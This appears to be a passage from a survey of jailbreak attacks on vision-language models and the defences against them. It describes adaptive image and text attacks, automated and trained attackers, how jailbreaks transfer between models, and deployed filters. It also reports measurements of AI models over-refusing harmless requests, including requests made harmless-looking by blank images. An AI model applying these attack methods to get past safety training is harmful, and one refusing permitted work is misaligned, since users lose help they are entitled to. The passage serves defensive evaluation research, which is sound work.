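Tests should therefore include several kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of their scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded every time. The comparison is uneven because hundreds of people put in far more varied effort than one algorithm, but it shows that automated tests alone can miss weaknesses.

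Researchers have found gradient attacks on text unreliable. GCG, for instance, evaluates 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a suffix of only 20 tokens. Gradient attacks are much easier to carry out through images.

### When a failed gradient looks like robustness

Researchers who worked on image classifiers learned not to treat a failed attack as good evidence that a defense works. Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences. Many of these defenses had only made the gradient useless to attackers, a problem that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called "obfuscated gradients" in 2018.

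Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the model receives it. A pixel at 0.53 becomes 0.5, and a tiny change to the pixel doesn't alter that, so the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the attack fails on every image. Yet a change of 0.03, within the usual budget of 8/255, takes the pixel to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The model receives a change more than three times as large as the one the attacker made. An attacker can find such changes by computing gradients with a smooth function in place of the rounding, much as Rando and colleagues did with Chameleon's tokenizer.

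A gradient can also mislead even when no step is blocked, for example if the attack's step size doesn't suit the defended model. A useful check is to remove all limits on the attacker's changes. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, note that in other domains an unlimited attack on continuous inputs should succeed every time, so a low ASR suggests a poor search.

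By that standard, SafeMLLM's average ASR of 1.5% against ImgJP is somewhat suspect, because ImgJP sets no limit on pixel changes. The attacker could in principle draw any typed jailbreak in the image. Part of the result may be genuine, since ImgJP needs one image that works for many requests and images can't produce every possible embedding. But Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimized images of this kind against 30 open VLMs, one at a time, and every attack worked on its target within 500 steps, whether or not the language backbone had safety training. None of those VLMs had SafeMLLM's training, so the comparison is inconclusive, but a stronger attack on SafeMLLM would be worth running.

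Results from image classification are also somewhat encouraging. Adversarial training gave real protection when developers optimized new noise throughout training, but not when they used a fixed collection of old attacks. The protection covered only the kinds of attack used in training. This favors adversary-aware DPO, Δ²LLaVA and SafeMLLM over refusal datasets, at least for optimized noise.

### Re-attacks on circuit breakers

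Schwinn and Geisler attacked the two text models that Zou and colleagues had released with circuit breakers. The attacker has the weights and can set the input embeddings to any values. Zou and colleagues had measured attack success rates of 15.7% for Mistral-7B and 9.6% for Llama-3-8B under this threat model. A different optimizer and starting point raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7% without extra computation. When Schwinn and Geisler then collected 20 answers to each request during the attack and counted a success if any of them was harmful, both rates reached 100%.

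Collecting 20 answers also gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers would flag at least one of 20 harmless answers about 64% of the time. The researchers checked 20 flagged answers by hand and found one false alarm, on a request that had other, clearly harmful answers. They also found three harmful answers among 20 that the judge had marked harmless. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain the high ASR.

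The same attack succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, including Llama-2-7B-Chat. So circuit breakers made a weak attack much less successful but gave no measurable protection against a stronger one. Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that an attacker can't realistically choose embeddings freely when a company keeps its model's weights private.

Nasr and colleagues removed that objection by using reinforcement learning to find ordinary text prompts, which reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers. They tested 12 defenses, including circuit breakers, and broke most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

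All 12 tests used text alone. Only three of the defenses change the weights of the model that answers: circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign. The other nine are safety prompts, separate detectors and hidden checks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page divert the model from its task. StruQ failed in every case tested, and the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with an adaptive search.

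The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting fixed test sets, but it includes no defense trained with images. Neither re-attack targeted LLaVA-NeXT with circuit breakers, but that model also accepts text, so an attacker might break it without an image.

### Images made on a public base model

A company may keep a safety-tuned VLM private after building it from a public one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, studied an attacker who has the base model's weights but can neither see nor query the tuned version. (Their attack has no connection with SEA, the training method that carries text safety over to images.)

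The team trained Qwen2-VL on MIS, the two-image safety dataset, and varied which parts of the model they updated. For their attack, they search for an image that still works when the base model's encoder varies slightly, as it might during fine-tuning, and combine it with a typed instruction to begin the answer agreeably. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench for Qwen2-VL-7B. Neither kind of image had a limit on pixel changes.

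| Parts trained on MIS | Ordinary optimized image | Simulated Ensemble Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Backbone | 43.1% | 93.1% |
| Backbone and projector | 46.3% | 92.6% |
| Backbone and vision encoder | 0.0% | 89.2% |
| Everything | 0.0% | 86.5% |

Ordinary optimized images stopped working once training changed the vision encoder, but the more careful attack still succeeded on 86.5% of requests, and on 96.4% with the 2B model. A developer who tested only the ordinary images would have wrongly concluded that full fine-tuning solved the problem.

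The image and the typed instruction both contributed to the attack's success. On the fully trained 7B model, the instruction alone had an attack success rate of 1.9%. An image optimized without the simulated changes to the encoder also gave 1.9%, and one optimized without the instruction gave 17.7%.

These ASRs come from a keyword check that counts an attack as successful if the model produces the requested agreeable opening and no stock refusal phrase, so some of the counted answers may contain little real harm. A separate test without the typed instruction suggests that the image did more than change the opening. When the fully trained model continued provocative texts, Google's Perspective classifier flagged 15.1% of the continuations without an attack and 58.2% with the image. The classifier detects offensive language, so this test doesn't show whether the image also makes the model give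 useful instructions for a crime.

The attacker never has access to the defended model, so the attack is not fully adaptive. Its success is more worrying for that reason, since an attacker with the tuned weights could use the same images and improve on them.

### Attackers that learn from the answers

An attacker who can query the model doesn't need gradients. *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced an automated attacker in which GPT-4o chooses among 17 attack styles, combines them, and revises the result after reading the target's answer, taking up to 30 steps per request. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, it scored 93.3% against Claude 4 Sonnet, while FigStep scored 1.7%.

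The same team fine-tuned InternVL3-38B in three ways and attacked each version again. JailbreakV is a collection of existing attacks, and ARMS-Bench contains about 30,000 successful attacks by the new attacker, paired with refusals that explain the problem. SI-Attack shuffles the contents of the text and image, and X-Teaming is another team's automated, text-only attack. The "ASRs" on StrongREJECT are average harmfulness scores rather than shares of requests. The EU AI Act column gives the share of requests that received the highest harmfulness rating.

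| Fine-tuning data | ARMS, StrongREJECT | ARMS, EU AI Act | X-Teaming, StrongREJECT | SI-Attack, StrongREJECT | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 87.7% | 82.7% | 67.7% | 63.8% |
| Harmless data | 95.0% | 89.2% | 80.8% | 66.5% | 64.9% |
| Harmless data and JailbreakV | 98.0% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 20.6% | 60.0% |
| Harmless data and ARMS-Bench | 69.6% | 29.2% | 17.3% | 0.0% | 64.5% |

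Training on JailbreakV made the model look much safer against SI-Attack but did not help against attackers that adapt. Training on ARMS-Bench worked far better. The fall from 82.7% to 17.3% on X-Teaming is the best sign that this training generalizes, because the training data came from a different attacker. The results against ARMS are less independent because ARMS also generated the training data, and even so the model scored 69.6% on StrongREJECT. The tests are small, with 60 requests from StrongREJECT and 65 based on the EU AI Act, so the 29.2% on the EU AI Act requests amounts to 19 requests.

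ARMS keeps a record of what worked, but the weights of its attacking model stay fixed. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) train the attacker itself. They first have language models rewrite the attacker's instructions based on groups of failed attacks, then use reinforcement learning to update its weights. They call this "meta-adaptive" jailbreaking because the attacker learns across many requests instead of starting again with each one.

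On MM-SafetyBench, the attacker's ASR against GPT-4o was 35.4% before any of this training. New instructions alone raised it to 68.7%, reinforcement learning alone to 63.2%, and both together to 82.0%. The target model was the same in every case, so a measured ASR can say as much about the effort behind the attack as about the defense. The trained attacker also reached 79.3% on Gemini 3 Pro and 83.0% on Seed 2.0 without further training. (The abstract gives slightly lower figures for all three.)

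Some of the lead over earlier attacks comes from milder categories. On questions about government decisions, the new attacker succeeded 85.2% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 26.9% for IDEATOR, an older attack that revises each request separately. On illegal activity, IDEATOR did slightly better, with 89.7% compared with 87.6% for the new attacker. The baseline figures need checking, because FigStep's results for GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro are identical in all 13 categories.

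Cui and colleagues tested safety prompts and external filters as defenses, but no published method of safety fine-tuning or adversarial training. Their results therefore don't show how well a VLM trained with SafeMLLM or adversary-aware DPO would resist the attack. Developers of such methods could run a demanding test by training the attacker against their own finished model.

### How far image attacks transfer

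Attackers without a model's weights are limited by how poorly image jailbreaks transfer from other models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether an image optimized to jailbreak one VLM would work on others, using a collection of more than 40 models. They found little or no transfer, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language backbone. An image optimized against eight VLMs at once jailbroke all eight but still didn't affect models outside the group.

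Image attacks transferred only between very similar models. The researchers started several VLMs from identical weights and trained some on additional data. An attack image made for the original model raised the rate of harmful, useful answers in the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% in the original. Further training on the same data gradually removed the effect. An image optimized on eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well as a direct attack, but did not transfer at all when the target's projector had first been through its own stage of training.

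The results from *Simulated Ensemble Attack* fit this pattern, because a safety-tuned model is closely related to its base. Wang and colleagues in effect simulated a group of related models instead of collecting real ones. Their images transferred poorly to GPT-4o, and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. A company that trains its own base model and keeps it private therefore has some protection that a company fine-tuning a public model lacks.

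Other results suggest that the limits on transfer are not fixed. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, also found that optimized images and text suffixes transferred poorly on their own, but combining them worked better. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025) reports that a single image made with LLaVA-1.6 had an attack success rate of 44.3% across nine unseen models. That attack targets the vision encoder's output rather than the whole model's answer, and its developers argue that many VLMs represent images in similar ways. Judging how much the image contributed would require knowing how often the same models comply when given an ordinary image.

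Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transferable image jailbreaks despite serious effort, but they don't claim that such jailbreaks are impossible. Their findings concern gradient-based images, so they are not evidence that a model can resist attackers such as ARMS, which can query the target directly and use typed text, diagrams or misleading context.

### Which defenses have faced a serious attempt

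The next table lists the main attacks used in each defense's original tests and any known attack by another team on the finished defense. "None known" doesn't mean that none exists, because such attacks often appear only as baselines in later papers, as the ImgJP result on VLGuard did.

| Defense | Main original attacks | Gradients from defended weights? | Similar to training attack or data? | Independent re-attack |
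|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | FigStep, reworded text, optimized noise | Yes, for noise | No | Reworded questions and optimized images |
| SPA-VL | Fixed test sets | No | Partly | Reworded questions |
| MIS | Fixed test sets | No | Partly | Images made on the base model |
| Textual unlearning | Fixed image-and-text jailbreaks | No | No | None known |
| BPO, Safe RLHF-V, SafeGRPO, SafeCap | Fixed test sets | No | Partly | None known |
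| E²AT | Text jailbreaks, FigStep, related pictures | No | Partly | None known |
| Adversary-aware DPO | Optimized noise, jailbreak text | Yes, for noise | Yes, for noise | None known |
| Δ²LLaVA | Optimized noise | Yes | Yes, but with larger budgets too | None known |
| SafeMLLM | Optimized images and suffixes, FigStep | Yes, for images and suffixes | Partly | None known |
| Circuit breakers on LLaVA-NeXT | Optimized noise | Yes | No attack in training | Text versions only |
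| ARMS-Bench | ARMS, X-Teaming, SI-Attack | No | Yes, for ARMS | None known |

Both reworded questions and optimized images clearly break VLGuard. Given enough attempts, rewording also defeated a LLaVA model trained on SPA-VL more often than not. Training on MIS failed to protect Qwen2-VL from images made using its base model, although the attack used unlimited noise and a lenient judge. Circuit breakers failed completely on text, so there is little reason to trust the untested multimodal version.

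No defense in the table has clearly withstood a serious jailbreak attempt by outsiders who knew how it worked. Adversary-aware DPO and SafeMLLM come closest, because their developers ran white-box attacks on the finished models. Δ²LLaVA's developers also ran white-box attacks, but these aimed to produce wrong descriptions and exact strings, not answers to harmful requests.

Apparently no one has tested textual unlearning, E²AT or the four preference methods in the table with an attack optimized against their final weights. Their low ASRs may partly reflect real robustness. But most of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested also had ASRs near zero before they were re-attacked, so the untested defenses deserve no more confidence than those did then.

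## Paired tests of over-refusal on benign images

A model that refused every request would withstand every attack, so a low attack success rate (ASR) means little without a check on harmless requests. In a paired test, researchers take a harmless request that looks risky, make a harmful twin with a similar picture or topic, and measure how often the model refuses each. If r_b is the refusal rate on the benign requests and r_h the rate on their harmful twins, the difference shows how well the model tells them apart:

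gap = r_h − r_b

The gap is zero for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. MSSBench has 1,820 image-text pairs, half safe and half unsafe, according to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025). A model's average score over the two halves is the same measure on a different scale, equal to 50% plus half the gap.

### How the benchmarks build their items

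*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) contains 300 harmless requests with images. A third of the images contain something that looks dangerous but doesn't matter, such as a model dinosaur in a zoo exhibit. Another third show harm in order to oppose it, as a poster against domestic violence does. The remaining requests allow a far-fetched harmful reading. In one, the image shows a girl holding a parrot, and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage".

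Language models suggested the scenarios. The team found or generated the pictures, discarded anything unnatural or harmful, and had crowd workers rate the rest. For 9% of the items, most of the five raters thought an AI could not answer without producing harmful content, so a refusal rate of a few percent may be reasonable. The team then added explicit malice to the scenarios to make 244 harmful counterparts.

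Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, instead keep the request fixed at "Describe the image", which is acceptable in itself, and change only the image. One image in each pair shows a typed instruction, such as a question about making a bomb. In the other, a language model has replaced the dangerous words, so the question is about a cake. The benchmark has 1,200 instructions of each kind, and each appears in its original form and in five variants, for example rotated or in a smaller font, for a total of 14,400 images.

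*CSR-Bench* has 296 over-refusal items in which the text sounds alarming but the image shows that the request is harmless. They include violent idioms, events in games, professional jargon and prompts that resemble known jailbreak templates. As with their safety examples, Liu and colleagues compare each item with a text-only version, not with a harmful twin.

### Counting refusals and partial help

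The benchmarks differ in what they count as a good answer. MOSSBench counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if the answer is wrong or irrelevant, and also accepts a helpful answer with a safety warning. It counts an answer as a refusal if it refuses before helping or only suggests alternatives. This measures willingness more than usefulness, so a damaged model that produced nonsense could score well. In *CSR-Bench*, a judging model gives credit for a normal response to the harmless request.

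DUAL-Bench adds a category called "safe completion" for partial help. In a safe completion, the model should describe the harmless parts of the image, such as the background and layout, and warn about the typed instruction without passing on its dangerous details. The table gives results for six of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Harmless images, refused | Harmful images, refused | Harmful images, safe completion |
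|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.3% | 20.1% | 5.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |

The last two columns seem to overlap. The benchmark's human baseline scores 100% on both, so an ideal answer must also count as a refusal. Most of GPT-5-Nano's refusals were probably safe completions, while almost none of GPT-4.1's were, a difference that the refusal rate alone doesn't show.

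GPT-5-Nano had the highest safe-completion rate of any model, at 12.9%, but the standard is strict. A model that only reads out a question about bombs gives no instructions for making them, and the user could already read the question in the image. Ren and colleagues accept that repeating such text is less risky than acting on it. The low scores show only that models rarely give this kind of partial help, so they are not evidence that the models' direct answers were dangerous.

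### Caution and discrimination in 2024 models

MOSSBench's twins make it possible to separate general caution from the ability to recognize harm. These figures come from the automated judge.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful twins refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 52.7% | 46.3 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.3% | 75.1% | 45.8 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 55.0% | 81.2% | 26.2 points |
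| Claude 3 Haiku | 49.3% | 67.4% | 18.1 points |
| IDEFICS-9B | 13.7% | 77.0% | 63.4 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.3% | 32.0% | 19.6 points |

Li and colleagues conclude that safer models are more oversensitive. That holds for several models, but IDEFICS-9B, a small open model, refused nearly as many harmful requests as Claude 3 Sonnet and only a quarter as many harmless ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro distinguished harmful requests from their harmless counterparts about equally well, although Gemini was much more cautious.

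On images that oppose harm, Claude 3 Haiku refused 58% of the harmless requests but only 27% of their harmful twins. The difference is large and in the wrong direction, though there seem to be only 44 twins of this kind. The model may have responded to the frightening part of the image without accounting for the user's intent.

To find the cause of the refusals, the team tested Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 30 cases that had triggered them. About 35% of the models' captions for these images were faulty. When the image contained an irrelevant object that looked dangerous, a correct caption often stopped the refusal. For the other two kinds of item, the models mostly kept refusing even when given both a correct caption and the user's intention, so better vision alone would fix only some over-refusal.

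### What safety training does to both rates

VLGuard training alone made LLaVA-1.5-7B worse at distinguishing safe from unsafe XSTest prompts, even though the trained model refused all the unsafe ones. The table uses results from Zong and colleagues, with the share of prompts answered converted to the share refused. Visual ability is their average score on tests with images.

| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Gap | Visual ability |
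|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 8.8% | 64.7 points | 61.4 |
| VLGuard alone | 100.0% | 58.4% | 41.6 points | 61.6 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 94.0% | 19.2% | 74.8 points | 62.8 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 text-only examples | 91.5% | 18.9% | 72.6 points | 61.5 |

With the LLaVA examples, the model distinguished safe prompts from unsafe ones better than before any safety training, but it still refused about twice as many safe prompts.

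XSTest contains no images, so Rong and colleagues used MOSSBench's harmless requests to test how the model treats alarming pictures. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which follow the same pattern as those for the 4B model. The ability column gives the average of five tests.

| Training | FigStep safety score | MOSSBench requests refused | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
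| None | 84.4 | 21.0% | 78.0 |
| VLGuard | 97.3 | 95.0% | 16.9 |
| TiS | 98.3 | 64.0% | 52.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 99.6 | 20.0% | 78.8 |

After VLGuard training, the model refused 285 of the 300 harmless requests. After SafeGRPO training, it refused only three fewer than the untreated model did, so it is safer to say that SafeGRPO did not increase over-refusal than that it reduced it.

VLGuard's result probably reflects how the team applied it as well as the dataset. The team trained the whole language model for three passes, and its description doesn't mention the extra helpful examples that Zong and colleagues found necessary. The model also lost most of its ordinary ability, which the team attributes partly to the model no longer following the answer format that the tests require. But format errors alone can't explain the 95%, since MOSSBench counts irrelevant answers as compliance.

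### Passing ability tests and failing these

VLGuard alone left LLaVA's visual ability score essentially unchanged, though the model then refused most safe XSTest prompts. This can happen because ordinary benchmarks mostly contain requests with nothing alarming. Suppose one in 100 benchmark questions mentions a weapon or shows blood, and training makes the model refuse exactly those. Its score falls by at most one point, which looks like noise, but a nurse or a crime novelist may find the model useless.

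*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports results for a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained with safety examples that all asked for locations. Its score on ordinary pointing tasks rose from 65.5% to 68.2%, but its refusals of harmless requests on MOSSBench rose from 15.3% to 55.0%.

A single ability test can also miss over-refusal. TiS training lowered Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score on MathVista, a test of math with images, by only 1.1 points, while the model's refusals on MOSSBench tripled. A lower ability score does not prove over-refusal, because training can also lower the score by damaging vision or reading, as some adversarial training does.

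### Refusals triggered by a blank image

The most controlled evidence that an image can cause over-refusal comes from *The Uncontrolled Variable*, which tested each text request once on its own and once with a plain white image attached. Every prompt in a condition came with the same file, so the image could not contain information about a particular request.

The prompts were 100 neutral instructions, 100 borderline prompts that sound toxic but are harmless, and 100 harmful prompts from the same benchmark as the borderline ones. Each cell gives the rate without the blank image, then with it.

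| Model | Neutral, refused | Borderline, refused | Harmful, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

In three of the four hosted models, refusals of borderline prompts rose by 23 to 51 points. Neutral prompts were mostly unaffected, so an ordinary test of helpfulness would have missed most of the change. The image also prevented some harmful answers, but the models gave far fewer of those to begin with.

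The first borderline sample covered only deception and harassment because the source file lists its prompts by category. The researchers repeated the test with 300 prompts from all ten categories and report that the first sample had understated over-refusal.

Several controls rule out simple explanations for the increase in refusals. A line drawing had a similar effect to the blank image, so blankness itself was not the cause. Telling the models to ignore the image as a meaningless placeholder reduced the increase by only 6 to 12 points. To test whether longer input caused the increase, the team padded the text prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B to about as many tokens as the prompts with images. The model refused 54% of the original prompts, 47% to 54% of the padded ones, and 73% to 86% of those with a blank image.

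Refusals by a company's external filter can't explain the whole effect. When Qwen3-VL-8B was self-hosted without any filter, the blank image still raised borderline refusals by 28 to 32 points in three separate runs. For Gemma-3-12B, the increase was seven points both when self-hosted and through a commercial host.

However, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B showed no significant increase in borderline refusals. In Pixtral, the blank image instead raised harmful answers from 48% to 81%, which resembles the earlier finding that blank images weaken LLaVA's refusals. The blank image hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's refusals rose from 14% to 40% when a system message told it to respond to the text and disregard any attached file, even though no file was attached.

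These experiments show that attaching the image changed refusals, but not why the models learned to react this way. People may attach images to risky requests more often than to safe ones, in which case some extra caution would be reasonable. The researchers could not measure whether people do this. They point out that such caution shouldn't depend on irrelevant details, yet changing the blank image from white to black raised Flash-Lite's refusals by 22 points. This is good evidence that the model relies on a crude cue, though such a cue can still be statistically useful.

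Safety training is a plausible cause of these refusals, since Qwen2-VL trained on VLGuard also refused harmless instructions more often when they came with a blank image. But the study compares finished models, so it can't show which part of their training caused the effect. It also doesn't test natural photographs.

### Remedies in training

Adding helpful examples to the training data is the simplest remedy, and for LLaVA they didn't need to contain images. Their form can matter, though. In the training data for the Qwen3-VL-8B version that refused 55.0% of MOSSBench requests, the only harmless safety-related examples were requests for locations. The version trained on the full mix, which also had harmless questions to answer in words, refused 24.7%. The two mixes also had different refusal examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless ones.

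Some of those examples were contrast pairs. Asking which person in a photograph is the researcher invites a stereotyped answer if the image contains no evidence. In the harmless version, added text states that the person on the left has a Ph.D. and leads a research project, while the other works in administration. Because the question is the same, the model has to learn to judge whether the evidence supports an answer. The team used the original model's own correct responses as training answers, which helps preserve its usual behavior.

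After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B rarely refused harmless requests related to the two training topics. Without the harmless safety-related examples, the model refused every harmless request for a location on BBQ-V, the stereotype test. Even with the full training mix, refusals on MOSSBench rose by about nine points, so the benefit was weaker on unfamiliar requests.

Using safety prompts instead of training also caused substantial over-refusal. A prompt that let Qwen3-VL-8B, without further training, return dummy coordinates as a refusal raised its refusals of harmless VLSU questions from 0% to 43.7%. A general safety prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro raised its refusals on MOSSBench from 29.3% to 45.3%.

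SafeGRPO rewards helping with safe requests, which may explain why it did not increase over-refusal. But its keyword check for refusals doesn't allow for safe completion, since a helpful answer that includes the word "unsafe" could lose half the reward. To teach safe completion, developers would need training answers that complete the harmless part of a request and a judge that can recognize them.

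### Weighing blocked harm against lost help

Whether a given amount of over-refusal is acceptable depends on how many requests are harmful. *The Uncontrolled Variable* gives a break-even formula. Let π be the harmful share of requests, Δ_benign the increase in refusals of harmless requests, and Δ_harmful the decrease in harmful answers. A change is worthwhile only if one harmful answer is worse than one false refusal by more than a factor of

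k* = ((1 − π) / π) · (Δ_benign / Δ_harmful)

Suppose LLaVA-1.5-7B receives 10,000 requests that sound alarming, and 2% of them are harmful. The 2% is hypothetical, and the XSTest rates stand in for the rates on real traffic.

| Training | Harmful requests answered, of 200 | Harmless requests refused, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 862 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 12 | 1,882 |
| VLGuard alone | 0 | 5,723 |

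Training with the helpful examples blocks 41 harmful answers and adds about 1,020 false refusals, or 25 for each harmful answer blocked. Leaving those examples out blocks the last 12 harmful answers but adds about 3,840 more false refusals, or 320 for each. A developer might accept even the second ratio if the requests are for explosives, but would be unlikely to if they are for rude jokes.

With a harmful share (π) of 20%, the two figures would be about 2 and 26. The second is about 13 times the first at any share, because π scales both by the same factor.

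## Evidence from deployed systems: trained refusals and external filters

Companies that offer VLMs to the public usually combine safety training with filters on the model's inputs and outputs and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. Unlike outsiders, the companies can tell which of these layers stopped a request, and they publish some of their test results in reports called system cards.

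### Image tests in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) accompanied the broad release of image input for GPT-4. *GPT-4V Safety Study Uncovers Visual Jailbreaks and Privacy Dangers*, a summary on the blog of the software vendor Galileo, reports that the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit instructions and 100% of requests to draw conclusions that an image doesn't support. These second-hand figures don't measure how well the model resisted attackers who adapted to it.

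OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares seven models on disallowed requests that combine text and an image. For five of these models, the table gives the share of answers that were not unsafe. Sol is the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, and Luna is the cheapest version.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
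| Extremism | 98.4% | 99.5% | 98.6% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Self-harm | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Erotic content | 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

OpenAI appears to have run these tests without its external safeguards, as it did for text, so the scores should reflect the models' own behavior. Scores have been close to the maximum since GPT-5.1, leaving little room for improvement. Luna gave more than twice as many unsafe answers on extremism as GPT-5.5 did, but OpenAI describes the declines in scores as statistically insignificant. If it used the usual 5% significance threshold and the requests were independent, that can be true only if the extremism set contains at most about 450 requests.

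No category in the table specifically covers instructions for crimes, a common subject of academic image jailbreaks. The table also has no harmless requests, so it can't show over-refusal. Newer models scored too well on the company's older text tests, so the company replaced them with harder ones drawn from real conversations. But it still uses the image tests it introduced with ChatGPT agent, an earlier product.

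OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same image tests and describes Astra's results as generally better than Sol's, with an insignificant decline on hate. The measure is now called "safe completion". OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from different system cards aren't directly comparable.

High scores on these tests don't show how often unsafe answers occur in use. To estimate that, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and counted the violations. It forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. But it left out conversations with images or other media, so there is no such forecast for image requests.

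GPT-5.2 scored between 98.6% and 99.8% on its developer's own image tests. But an outside evaluation, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), found that vision-language safety fell substantially in every model under adversarial testing, despite strong results on standard benchmarks. Both findings can be right, because a model that refuses plain requests may still comply with disguised ones.

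System cards also compare finished models that differ in size, data and training. Without a version of the same model that had no image safety training, nobody can tell from these scores how much that training contributed.

### Filters that read images

In their 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues sort defenses by whether they act on the input, in the encoder, in the generating model or on the output. Deployed systems combine several of these.

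The simplest input check is hash matching, in which a program computes a short fingerprint of an uploaded image and compares it with those of known illegal images. OpenAI uses this for child sexual abuse material, together with a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organization, that looks for material not yet on any list. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, fewer than five such classifiers are on sale, and their makers have little incentive to publish how well the classifiers work. This may be changing, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for an image classifier of this kind.

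General moderation models cover more kinds of harm, but not always in images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free filter that accepts text and images, but only six of its 13 categories work on images: three for self-harm, two for violence and one for sexual content. The categories for hate, harassment and illicit instructions work only on text, so none of them covers a request for burglary instructions that a user puts in an image alongside a harmless typed prompt, as in FigStep.

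Developers can address such gaps by turning the image into text. One model transcribes any writing in the image and describes the rest, and a text filter then checks this description together with the user's prompt. Captioning also makes use of safety training that a model has received only in text, which is probably why captions made LLaVA's answers safer on VLSafe. But a caption can leave out the dangerous detail, and captioning delays the answer if the check runs before the VLM. Two text-only models still failed most VLSBench questions even when the captions described the danger.

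A filter can instead read the image and the prompt together and reason about them. OpenAI described a multimodal safety model of this kind in September 2026 for ChatGPT Images 2.5. It checks the text and images given to the image generator, then the finished picture. A similar filter could screen requests to a VLM, though results on generated pictures wouldn't show how well it judges written answers.

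### System prompts and output checks

Safety instructions in a system prompt can improve a model's behavior without a separate classifier. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single requests and in longer conversations, compared with the model without them. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference shows what the instructions added to the training. The result covers harmful requests in general. For requests with images, a safety prompt may also increase unnecessary refusals. In the earlier MOSSBench experiment, a general safety prompt made Gemini 1.5 Pro refuse many more harmless requests.

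Output filters have an advantage with VLMs because the answer is text. A filter that checks only the answer can recognize instructions for a weapon without the image, and noise in the image can't distort its input. But it can miss answers that are harmful only in context, such as "the one on the left" or a pair of coordinates. Detecting those requires a filter that also receives the image.

OpenAI screens GPT-5.6 for biological, chemical and cyber misuse in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns one of these subjects. If so, a slower reasoning model assesses the content and can block the answer. Sol and the family's middle model, Terra, also have activation classifiers, which look for signs of harmful content in the model's hidden activations as it generates text. When one flags the output, the system stops showing new text to the user until a second check confirms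 or dismisses the flag.

Activation classifiers could have particular trouble with images. The text-trained classifiers that Zou and colleagues built for LLaVA missed most harmful inputs with images. A developer who trained such a filter mostly on text would therefore need to test it separately on images.

### Catch rates, false alarms and delay

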